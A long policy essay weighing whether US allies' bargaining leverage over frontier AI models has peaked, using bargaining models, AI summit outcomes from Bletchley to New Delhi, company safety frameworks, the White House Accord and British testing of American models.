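# Has allied bargaining leverage over frontier AI already peaked? Weighing the evidence from 2023 to 2026

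## What allied leverage over frontier AI is and how to test for a peak

Allied bargaining leverage over frontier AI is the ability of US allies to get better terms on the most capable general-purpose models of the day because the other side would lose something if the allies refused to deal. These allies include the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the states of the European Union. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most of these models, and the US government can decide who abroad may use them. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two strongest models, then lifted the ban. Writers on AI and foreign policy disagree about what this means for allied leverage. Some think it is shrinking or already gone, so governments that wait will get worse terms than they could get today. Others expect it to last, and a few doubt that there is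 much to bargain over.

The allies are among what the literature calls middle powers, states other than the US and China with real economic or technological weight. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, define them as states that have no frontier developer at home but do have a market or a regulator that developers must take into account. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but with too little computing power to count as frontier developers. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra, in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), objects that the label casts Europe as a supplicant before any bargaining begins. That is a fair complaint about the term, but each of these states still has to govern models from companies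 that, as Schwab and colleagues put it, it "cannot license or tax".

### What the allies want from a bargain

Most accounts put access to the best models first. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, distinguished three grades of access in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast on AI. The lowest is commercial parity, which means that models on sale in the US are also sold in the allied country. The next is access to restricted releases such as Anthropic's Mythos model, which only selected institutions could use. The highest is parity for governments. Leicht thinks an ally can get commercial parity by offering something the companies want, such as sites where data centres can be built quickly. The higher grades depend more on security, because an ally has to show that its firms and agencies meet American standards, including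 on their ties to China. Anyone claiming that leverage has peaked therefore needs to specify which grade they mean.

Allies also want a say over the rules under which companies test and release these models, but their own laws give them little. Schwab and colleagues catalogued what twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, had adopted by 30 July 2026 on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen had adopted measures in at least three of these areas. Yet only 22% of the provisions were legally binding, and no jurisdiction outside the EU placed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The count covers only law and official guidance, and governments can also influence testing through technical institutes or private talks. Still, most allies have to bargain for a say over safety.

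The remaining aim is protection against later domination. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, considers a scenario in which US companies develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and the American economy then dwarfs all others. Davidson wants allies to insist beforehand on systems that would refuse to help Washington crush them. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, describes a more ordinary threat, in which the dominant power might want a country's land, a military base or a resource, and a country without economic leverage could do very little about it. Timing matters more for protection than for access, because an ally that loses access can regain it a month later, but protection is worth nothing if it arrives after the balance of power has tipped.

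States also face a trade-off between access and protection, which the Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* frames as a choice between dependency and weakness. Adopting American or Chinese systems exposes states to service restrictions, data theft and poor terms of trade, but those that hold back to avoid these risks may fall behind economically and militarily.

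### The scale of the imbalance

AI investment is heavily concentrated in the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), drawing on the Stanford AI Index, puts US private investment in AI in 2025 at nearly $286 billion, more than 23 times China's reported $12.4 billion, though the Chinese figure excludes much state-directed funding. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives just over $109 billion for the US in 2024, so the US total rose to more than two and a half times that amount in a year. Five US companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) may make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI.

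The EU's main effort looks small by comparison. In February 2025 it announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", which are very large AI data centres. The European Commission opened a tender on 30 July 2026 that offers up to €10 billion of public money for up to seven of them, and it hopes to draw at least €20 billion from private investors. The combined €30 billion is about $35 billion, a twentieth of what the five American companies may spend this year alone. Brookings reckons that a credible joint effort by Europe, Japan and South Korea, confined to industrial and physical AI, would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the instruments now within reach could provide tens of billions. Leicht roughly estimates that an allied project to build a true frontier model would cost $500 billion over four years.

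Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, follows the same pattern. As of May 2025, the US had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%, according to Segal, leaving 10% for everyone else. Winter-Levy (2026), in *The AI Divide*, also puts the two countries' combined share of compute at 90%, and their AI investment at more than twice that of all other states combined. Allies' positions differ, however. South Korea produced eight of the notable AI models of 2025, according to its science ministry, compared with 59 for the US and 35 for China.

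None of this measures leverage, because the gap in budgets has two opposing effects. An ally that cannot build its own frontier models is in a weaker position, but a company that spends on this scale needs customers, and many of them live abroad. *Europe’s AI Strategy* (Sigl-Glöckner, Görlich and Marx, 2026) even argues that the American labs' business model depends on the European market. Judging which effect is larger requires asking what each side would have if the talks failed.

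### Leverage as the value of walking away

Economists treat bargaining power as a matter of outside options. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, states the principle in a line: rents go to the party with more bargaining power, and bargaining power depends on what each party could do instead. A simple formula makes this exact. Take the total value that a deal would create, subtract what each side would have without it, and split the remainder equally:

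ally's result = ally's no-deal value + ½ × (total value − ally's no-deal value − leader's no-deal value)

This is the simplest case of the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. "Leader" means whoever controls the frontier models, whether Washington or a company. The table applies the formula to a total value of 100. The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured the real ones.

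| Situation | Ally's no-deal value | Leader's no-deal value | Gain from a deal | Ally's result | Leader's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 40 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| The leader comes to need the ally less | 10 | 70 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| The ally then finds a better alternative | 25 | 70 | 5 | 27.5 | 72.5 |

The ally's share has a floor, which is the value it would get without a deal, at first 10. It also has a ceiling, which is the total of 100 minus the leader's own no-deal value, at first 40, leaving 60. An equal split of the range between them gives the ally 35. If the leader's no-deal value rises to 70, the ceiling drops to 30 and the ally gets 20. If the ally's floor then rises to 25, it gets 27.5. Most of the evidence on allied leverage concerns either the floor or the ceiling. Allied chip machinery, power supplies and customers keep the ceiling up because the leader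 would be worse off without them. Open-weight models, which anyone with enough compute can download and run, keep the floor up.

When the total grows, a government could sign better deals every year even as its share of the total falls. If AI becomes more valuable and the total rises to 150 while the leader's no-deal value goes to 70, the ally ends with 45. That is more than the 35 it began with, but only 30% of the total instead of 35%. Anyone who says that leverage has peaked should therefore specify whether they mean the amount or the share.

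Threats also work by changing what each side would get without a deal. Davidson argues that allies should be ready to turn to China, and eventually to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment, if the US denies them adequate access. In the second row of the table, the leader's no-deal value is 70 and the ally's is 10. If carrying out such a threat would cut these to 50 and 5, the ally's result would rise from 20 to 27.5, provided the leader believes the threat. Any credible threat improves the position of the side making it if it would hurt the other side more. The US can make such threats too. Leicht warned in the 80,000 Hours interview that Washington could answer an independent allied AI project with tariffs on unrelated goods or by withdrawing intelligence cooperation, and a country that relies on the US for its defence already has a low no-deal value.

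The equal split is an assumption. A side that can wait usually gets more than half, and so does one that knows more about what the other needs. The formula also assumes that both parties keep to the deal, and Caffarra's criticism applies most strongly to that assumption.

### Why the allies are not one bargainer

Allies do not bargain as a single party, and this affects how much they can ask for. Suppose a leader would have 100 with two allies on board, 80 with only one and 40 with neither. Each ally bargaining alone can ask for at most 20, because that is what the leader would lose if that ally left. Together they could ask for up to 60. The gap arises because each can stand in for the other, as two countries with spare land and electricity can. If allies instead supply things that are useless without each other, a single holdout can demand nearly as much as the whole group. A country with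 a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that one of them can hold up the rest of the chain, has less need of a coalition.

Governments have reasons to act alone. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the UK, South Korea and Japan still feel fairly good about their bilateral relations with Washington and would hesitate to work with the European Union, given its record of announcing projects and failing to build them. Brookings notes that EU members also compete with each other over where compute will go, whose national champion will lead and who will pay. Governments' strategies differ too. The pathways Chatham House lays out for middle powers include becoming indispensable by specialising and aligning with a superpower. A country that has aligned with a superpower will not readily join a threat organised by countries that chose to specialise.

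Allies may therefore obtain less because they are disunited, even if AI has not changed. Governments can, in principle, repair disunity.

### Telling a peak from a dip

Allied leverage has peaked if it declines and stays down for structural reasons, such as the US learning to do without allied inputs or the best models pulling so far ahead that no alternative is worth having. If it can recover once a policy or a government changes, the decline is a dip. The two look the same while they are happening. Alternatively, leverage may never have been large, in which case there was nothing to peak, or it may still be rising.

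An event is evidence of a peak to the extent that it is more likely after a peak than during a dip. If an official starts with even odds, a harsh American measure that had a 60% chance of happening after a peak and a 50% chance during a dip should raise the official's estimate of a peak only to about 55%. If the chance during a dip were 20%, the same measure would justify an estimate of 75%. Dramatic events are often weak evidence, because a transactional administration may treat its allies roughly whether or not the underlying structure has shifted. Five such events from the same administration are also not five independent pieces of evidence, because they share a cause and a change of president might reverse them all.

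Comparisons over time have to involve the same ally making the same kind of request to the same counterpart. A summit declaration from 2023 and a tariff deal from 2025 differ in almost everything, including what the allies were asking for. A better comparison would take one grade of access, such as commercial parity, and track what a single government could get at each date and what it had to give in return.

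Allies may also have leverage they don't use, so a lack of concessions doesn't prove that they are weak. Some early data-centre agreements include no promise of access to frontier models. Leicht's explanation, at least in the Norwegian case, is that the negotiations took place before anyone felt an acute need for such a promise. Brookings notes that the US depends on lithography systems, memory chips and production equipment from Europe, Japan and South Korea, but advises against using these supplies to apply pressure because that could provoke a confrontation. Governments that follow this advice will win few concessions, however much leverage they have.

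Allies bargain separately with Washington and the companies, which have different no-deal values. The companies want revenue, sites and electricity. The government cares about security and its contest with China, and it can overrule the companies. Davidson and Leicht both think that if an ally hosts a company's data centres in return for guaranteed access, the company has a reason to lobby Washington on the ally's behalf. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, objected that the labs would be powerless once the government had made up its mind. Leicht answered that a model sold openly to every American firm cannot be too dangerous for allies to have. That is a persuasive case for giving allies the same commercial access as American firms, but much less so for giving them restricted models, as Leicht largely concedes. Segal points out that the companies could also cut off weaker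 states themselves in a dispute over taxation or content moderation.

Market regulation is the other lever over companies, but its strength is disputed. Brookings credits the European market with changing how large US technology firms behave. But Schwab and colleagues report an argument that AI rules constrain companies less than the EU's data-protection law did. That law made firms rebuild their data systems, and once they had done so, a weaker version for other markets saved them no money. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. They also report the counter-argument that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so a company that signs the code will find it cheaper to follow it worldwide. If the first view is right, Europe can get documents from the companies but not much change in their models.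 Still, neither lever is trivial. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* records that the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Mistral joined the G7 leaders at their June 2026 meeting in the French Alps, and the experts in its survey expected the EU to be an important driver of global AI governance.

Lastly, a poor deal on AI may have little to do with AI. The UK–US Technology Prosperity Deal was supposed to deepen cooperation on technology, including data centres, but according to Leicht, the US brought food safety standards into the talks in December 2025. A disappointing result may therefore reflect Britain's weakness in trade generally. One check is to compare how the same ally fared in talks on other subjects in the same months. If it did badly in those too, the AI result is weak evidence about its leverage over AI.

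### Speed, premium and the Carnegie matrix

Whether a decline would last depends on how the technology develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), written with Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil of the Carnegie Endowment, sorts possible futures by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", meaning how much more useful the leading models are than open or low-cost substitutes. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small premium gives four worlds, which the paper calls Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

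Chokepoint World has fast progress and a large premium. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot copy. Huge quantities of compute drive the gains, the labs find ways to block distillation (training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one), and the US keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has the means and the motive to restrict access. An ally's floor falls because its alternatives get worse by comparison, and its ceiling falls too unless the US still needs something from it. A peak in allied leverage is most plausible in this world. Winter-Levy and co-authors also think a place in the supply chain is worth most here, so a country with a real chokepoint might gain leverage while its neighbours lose theirs.

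The other names fit the remaining combinations fairly well, and each one's bargaining logic follows from the no-deal values. Slow progress with a large premium is presumably Tiered Access. In that scenario, the best models stay clearly better, but a year's delay does less harm. Allies have time to renegotiate, so their losses would tend to be temporary dips. What they can use will depend mostly on which tier Washington puts them in.

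In Transform or Die, where progress is fast and the premium is small, any ally refused access loses little because a cheap model does nearly the same job. The danger is adopting too slowly. Bargaining with American companies over safety would achieve less, however, because models outside their control would soon have the same capabilities. In Adopt for Advantage, where progress is slow and the premium is small, models become close to a commodity, so neither side has or needs much leverage over access.

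The paper adds that the variables are not independent and that the world may move between quadrants. This matters for the test because a fall in leverage while progress is fast and the premium is wide would reverse if cheap models caught up. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* adds a third consideration, which is whether AI's value turns out to be mainly military or mainly economic. A great power can keep a military advantage to itself at modest cost, whereas an economic lead brings returns only when the technology spreads through the economy, and ideally to allies too. A great power could therefore treat allies quite differently in two worlds with the same speed of progress and the same premium.

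### Where the main writers disagree

Davidson makes the starkest case for acting early. In the first stage of the plan, allies keep as much economic and military weight as they can, chiefly by securing access to frontier AI. In the second, they use that weight to make sure that superintelligence, once it exists, will not help the US disempower them. Davidson argues that waiting loses leverage in the second stage, because the longer allies wait to push for this assurance, the further ahead the US will be. This relies on a compounding argument. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* gives the purest version, which is that if the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI, the leader's advantage can only grow. The argument depends entirely on that condition. Davidson is less pessimistic about the first stage, which might be enough by itself, because AI creates value only in combination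 with factories, labour and expertise, most of which lie outside the US. Davidson also concedes that the second stage has a serious weakness. To bind itself permanently, the US would have to hand military and political power irrevocably to AI systems, and other countries would struggle to verify that it had.

Leicht gives the allies a little longer. The podcast High Variance summarises the view as a window that "may be measured in low single-digit years rather than decades". Leicht's remedy, which dates back to *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, is for allies to occupy a bottleneck between AI progress and its real-world effects, so that America builds the models and allies supply what it takes to turn them into medicines, robots and factories. Leicht sounds more hurried in the 80,000 Hours interview, from the weeks when Anthropic's Fable model was unavailable to everyone. Leicht had expected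 at least another year to set up deals for access, and thought that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the price of an allied frontier model. Leicht also said the plan would change if Washington blocked such deals or restricted chips even for data centres in allied countries.

Brookings says the window is still open, but that these countries are "already late" and that long development times make delay especially dangerous. American and Chinese platforms could become too deeply embedded in European and Asian industry to dislodge while governments argue over who hosts what, a risk that doesn't depend on superintelligence. The best opening is in hospitals, power grids, ports and other places where the operator's nationality matters more than the price. This argument that the window is closing is easier to check than Davidson's because one can observe how far the platforms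 have spread. It also implies that procurement and investment should come before negotiation.

Caffarra disputes the premise of Leicht's plan, that closer integration with American labs would give Europe leverage over them, and wants Europe to build its own infrastructure instead. She argues that once a factory runs on one company's model and infrastructure, it has no outside option, and that no contract survives for long as circumstances change. In her account, Europe has already been through this with search engines and app stores that promised fair terms to the businesses built on top of them. The formula shows where she and Leicht disagree. In the second row, the ally gets 20. If integration raises the total from 100 to 130 but reduces the ally's no-deal value to zero, the ally's gain or loss depends on the lab's no-deal value. If the lab comes to rely on allied factories and its no-deal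 value drops from 70 to 60, the ally gets 35. If the lab instead absorbs the know-how and its no-deal value rises to 100, the ally gets 15, less than before even though the total has grown. So the disagreement is largely a practical one about whether industrial data and expertise would stay with the firms that own them, which Caffarra doubts. Her argument applies most strongly to deep industrial integration and somewhat less to an ally that sells chip machinery, because the seller keeps its knowledge.

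In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman takes the bleakest view, arguing that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. But Washington may be short of time too. Stanford FSI's memo *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the American lead as a "narrow—and likely diminishing—window" for shaping how the technology spreads. Anthropic also writes of a window, but for the US and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. These windows are easily confused, and evidence that one is closing is only weak evidence about the others.

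Some writers doubt that a decisive lead is coming at all. Segal notes that superintelligence "is not a given" and that some researchers are sceptical, though he allows that self-improving AI could put the leaders permanently out of reach. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), argues that the race for the frontier matters to the US and China, but that other states can get all the AI they strategically need without building frontier models, because open models keep catching up, at least for now. In June 2026, after the American ban on foreign users, Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues still thought a cut-off was the wrong thing to worry about. They wanted Europe to concentrate on using AI widely and on its strength in chipmaking hardware. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* similarly argues that middle powers gain from not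 having to run a race they were never going to win. If these writers are right, the allies' worst case is better than Davidson or Leicht suppose, and losing a few years of bargaining over access would do them fairly little harm.

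## Comparing what allies won at AI summits from 2023 to 2026

Governments held four international summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park, South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second in Seoul, France hosted the third in Paris, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi. The discussion shifted from mostly catastrophic risk and testing at Bletchley to mostly investment and adoption by New Delhi. This shift does not by itself show that allies lost influence.

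| Summit | Who signed, who refused | What governments promised | What companies promised | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | To study frontier risks together and meet again; ten countries and the EU also backed testing before and after release | To work with governments on testing their next models | Britain built a testing institute; testing stayed voluntary |
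| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US; China attended but did not sign | To propose shared thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | 16 companies, later 20, to publish safety frameworks and hold back models whose severe risks they could not control | 12 of the 20 had published frameworks by late 2025; the Paris statement contained no thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China; the US and UK refused | To pursue open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Mainly investment | Few promises specific enough to check |
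| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations, including the US and China | Nothing concrete; support for voluntary projects such as pooling research capacity | Voluntary measures led by industry | Nothing binding to keep |

The number of signatories is a poor measure of cooperation at the summits. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists less than a third as many countries as endorsed the New Delhi text. But Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the New Delhi text contained no concrete commitments, and such a declaration is easy to sign. The totals also depend on which document one counts. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces a leaders' declaration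 backed by ten countries and the EU, and a ministers' statement from the next day backed by 27 countries and the EU.

Refusals to sign are more informative, but they also need careful interpretation. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement under a new administration that disliked international AI rules. Britain refused for nearly the opposite reason, saying the text was too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. China signed at Bletchley, did not sign at Seoul and signed again at Paris, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, also records. These decisions do not fit a steady loss of allied influence.

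### What Washington conceded at Bletchley

US support for the Bletchley agenda does not prove that the allies could have made the US agree, because Washington already held much the same view. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI two days before the summit opened, and Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) judged that the order contained more concrete actions than the summit produced. Axios also noted that nobody had settled which models governments would test, or when. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the allies could not sustain the American half of the agenda without his support.

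The detailed terms were also less generous to the allies than the headlines. On the second day at Bletchley, ten countries, the EU and the leading companies agreed a statement on testing, without China. In the version the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023), each government would ensure that outside evaluators examined frontier models developed in its own country, and would share the results with other countries where the model was going on sale, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". Because most frontier models came from the US, this left most of the oversight to Washington and promised its allies only the results, with conditions. A separate clause preserved each government's right to protect its own citizens from models in use there, but gave no right to inspect a model before release.

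The companies adopted the same principle at Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the full text, shows that they agreed to share details too sensitive for publication with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments". A home government is that of the country where a company has its headquarters, which is France for Mistral and the US for Anthropic and OpenAI. The wording allows American companies to share these details with a British testing institute but doesn't oblige them to. So even in 2023 and 2024, which most accounts treat as the high point of allied leverage, the allies had agreed to a system in which the US supervised the models that mattered. Any decline in their leverage over safety since then therefore started from a modest level.

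### How the companies kept their Seoul promises

The Seoul commitments are the most specific thing the allies obtained at any of the four summits. The companies that signed undertook to assess severe risks, define the point at which they become intolerable, and publish a framework explaining this before the Paris summit. They also undertook not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that others had joined by February 2025.

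*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, shows that twelve of the twenty eventual signatories had published a framework and six had not. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI running on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts IBM and Samsung as failures, and finds that none of the three Chinese signatories had published anything. More than half of the frameworks were announced only in 2025, the year of the deadline, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

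On METR's list, nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework. Of the four signatories from allied countries, Canada's Cohere and South Korea's Naver did so, Samsung did so in part, and France's Mistral did not. The allies therefore did better at getting American companies to keep their promises than some of their own. The summit can't take full credit for the American frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted theirs before Seoul, and the organisers modelled the commitments on them. But it may have led to the other six, from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI and the start-up Magic.

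Publishing a framework also requires little of a company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so strict criteria cannot fully explain the low scores. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, although setting such limits was a central part of the Seoul text. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

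The promise to hold back dangerous models has fared worst. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, three days after the New Delhi declaration, Anthropic (2026) released a rewritten policy. The company confirmed that it would no longer abide by the commitment to pause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic can argue that it kept to the literal terms of the Seoul commitments, because the signatories had reserved the right to change their approach as long as they explained the change in public. That clause shows why a voluntary text is weak evidence of leverage. A company makes a real concession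 when it accepts a restriction it would otherwise have refused, and here the signatories could drop the restriction once it began to limit what they did.

The frameworks later gained legal force, though mostly not through the summits. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and fines them up to $1 million per violation if they break it. The Seoul summit helped make these frameworks normal, and the EU and California then made them enforceable. This gives an allied government that wants a lasting say over safety more reason to use market regulation than to host another summit.

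### Why the subject changed from risk to investment

American policy is the most obvious probable cause of the drift towards investment. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, recalled that Vice President Vance had used the Paris summit to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Common Dreams reported that Kratsios also said in New Delhi, "we totally reject global governance of AI". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the official American aims there as spreading American AI and selling it to allies. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted that the declaration's support for "industry-led voluntary measures" suited the Trump administration's positions.

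The hosts had begun to widen the agenda while Biden was still president, which complicates this account. In May 2024, almost six months before the US election, the leaders at Seoul gave innovation and inclusivity the same standing as safety, and their declaration called the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". France then used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of mostly private investment, and the European Commission launched InvestAI there. Both wanted a domestic AI industry, and France had a national champion in Mistral that stood to gain little from a summit about catastrophic risk. India wanted development and wider access. These governments moved away from safety more because of their own priorities than because of outside pressure.

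If lost leverage were the main cause, there should be cases of allied hosts asking for stronger safety terms and failing to get them. The best candidate is the unfinished work on risk thresholds. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers from 27 countries and the EU aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement has none. However, the whole group failed to deliver, most of its members were allies, and France chaired the summit. American bargaining strength is hard to blame for this, at least for the eight months before Trump took office.

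Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) offers a third explanation, that coordination has failed because the politics and economics of AI make it nearly impossible. The US and China put national advantage first, and middle powers struggle to close a widening gap in capacity. On this view, the summits could not have achieved much at any date, and the practical advice is to prepare for an AI crisis, after which governments might be willing to act. This is consistent with the possibility that allies never had much leverage over safety.

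Some drift towards investment was therefore likely whether or not allied leverage had peaked. Suppose an official thinks this drift had an 80% chance of happening if leverage had peaked and a 70% chance if it had not. If the official initially thought a peak was 50% likely, seeing the drift should raise that estimate only to about 53%, so a government shouldn't rush into a deal because of the summit texts alone.

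### The White House Accord

Events in September 2026 are harder for the allies to explain away, because Washington returned to AI safety without them. On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use the term for AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

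All six, counting SpaceX as the owner of xAI, had also made the Seoul commitments, and both bargains are voluntary, so they can be compared fairly directly. At Seoul, the companies had to explain how outsiders were involved in checking their work, "if at all". Under the Accord, they have to hire outsiders to do this by a fixed date about three months after signing. Stelling and colleagues had found this kind of oversight largely missing from the Seoul frameworks, with seven of the twelve companies scoring zero on internal audit. On paper, the US president obtained in one autumn a check that two allied hosts had not obtained in 2024. It is still unknown whether the companies will meet the deadline. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting their models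 from theft.

No allied government signed the Accord, and none appears to have helped write it. Allied governments were also left out of a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which followed an executive order of 2 June that year and gave the US federal government priority access to the models. The framework's terms were confidential, and in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), American advocacy groups asked the president to publish them. If American groups could not read the framework, allied publics could not either, though their governments may have learned more in private.

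This is still weaker evidence of a peak than it first appears. Washington had always been able to deal with its own companies directly. In July 2023, months before Bletchley, the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven of them, including testing before release, and no ally signed those either. But in 2023 Washington then took the subject to a meeting its allies had organised, whereas in 2026 it went elsewhere. Four days before the Accord, the White House announced an agreement with Beijing to set up a direct channel for AI incidents, as reported in *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The allies had no part in that either. An administration that prefers bilateral deals might have behaved the same way at any time, so this change is only slight evidence of a peak.

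### British testing of American models

The evidence against decline is strongest in Britain. At Bletchley, the government launched the AI Safety Institute, whose first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In April 2026, AISI evaluated Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). AISI has kept its access, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) includes results from a version of Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic had not yet released.

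This case is a fairer comparison than any summit text, because the same ally has made the same kind of request to the same companies over three years. Britain gets more from those requests now than it did in 2023. The result also lasted through a change of government in Washington and two changes of prime minister in London, which would be unlikely if it had depended on goodwill at one summit.

But access for testing only tells the British state what a model can do, and perhaps what to defend against. It doesn't give a ministry or a British firm the right to use the model. The access is also voluntary. Schwab and colleagues found that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding duty of evaluation on developers, so an American company could stop cooperating without breaking British law. AISI keeps its access mainly because it offers companies expert testing informed by a government's knowledge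 of security threats. A company that turned AISI away would lose that testing, but the loss would probably be small compared with the revenue from a new model.

The access also belongs to Britain rather than to the allies as a group. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, told Reuters that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI, and named France, Germany and Canada as partners. Their interest suggests that few of them could get the same access on their own. If Britain shared its methods and results, the other countries would know more about the models, but the companies could refuse them just as easily as before.

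### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham now wants to turn this expertise into an international agreement. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham will use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four elements:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
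- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is to publish proposals for new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026, and Burnham has offered its help to other countries. The leaders' summit in Manchester follows in November 2027, according to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

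Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have responded publicly to the Compact, but both have given hints. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports a White House official saying that the US would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. On 2 September, the members agreed a text that opens with productivity, competitiveness and growth, reproduced in the G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026). They also endorsed non-binding, American-backed principles that advise against new regulatory agencies. Britain will therefore be asking governments to add to a position they accepted only recently. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump has called warnings of existential danger a "HOAX", but also that Burnham said the president has acknowledged some risks.

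Beijing's language is closer to Burnham's. On a visit to Washington in September, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, which is almost the Compact's first element. China may still not accept outside checks on its developers, and it is building its own international AI organisation. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of an analysis by Politico, describes the task as bridging American reservations and Chinese ambitions, with agreement on technical standards as the first step. Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) suggests a way round the superpowers, recommending that Britain build "coalitions of the willing" with other middle powers on different subjects, including through the G20. Such a coalition could agree common standards without American consent, but it would have to make American companies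 want to meet them.

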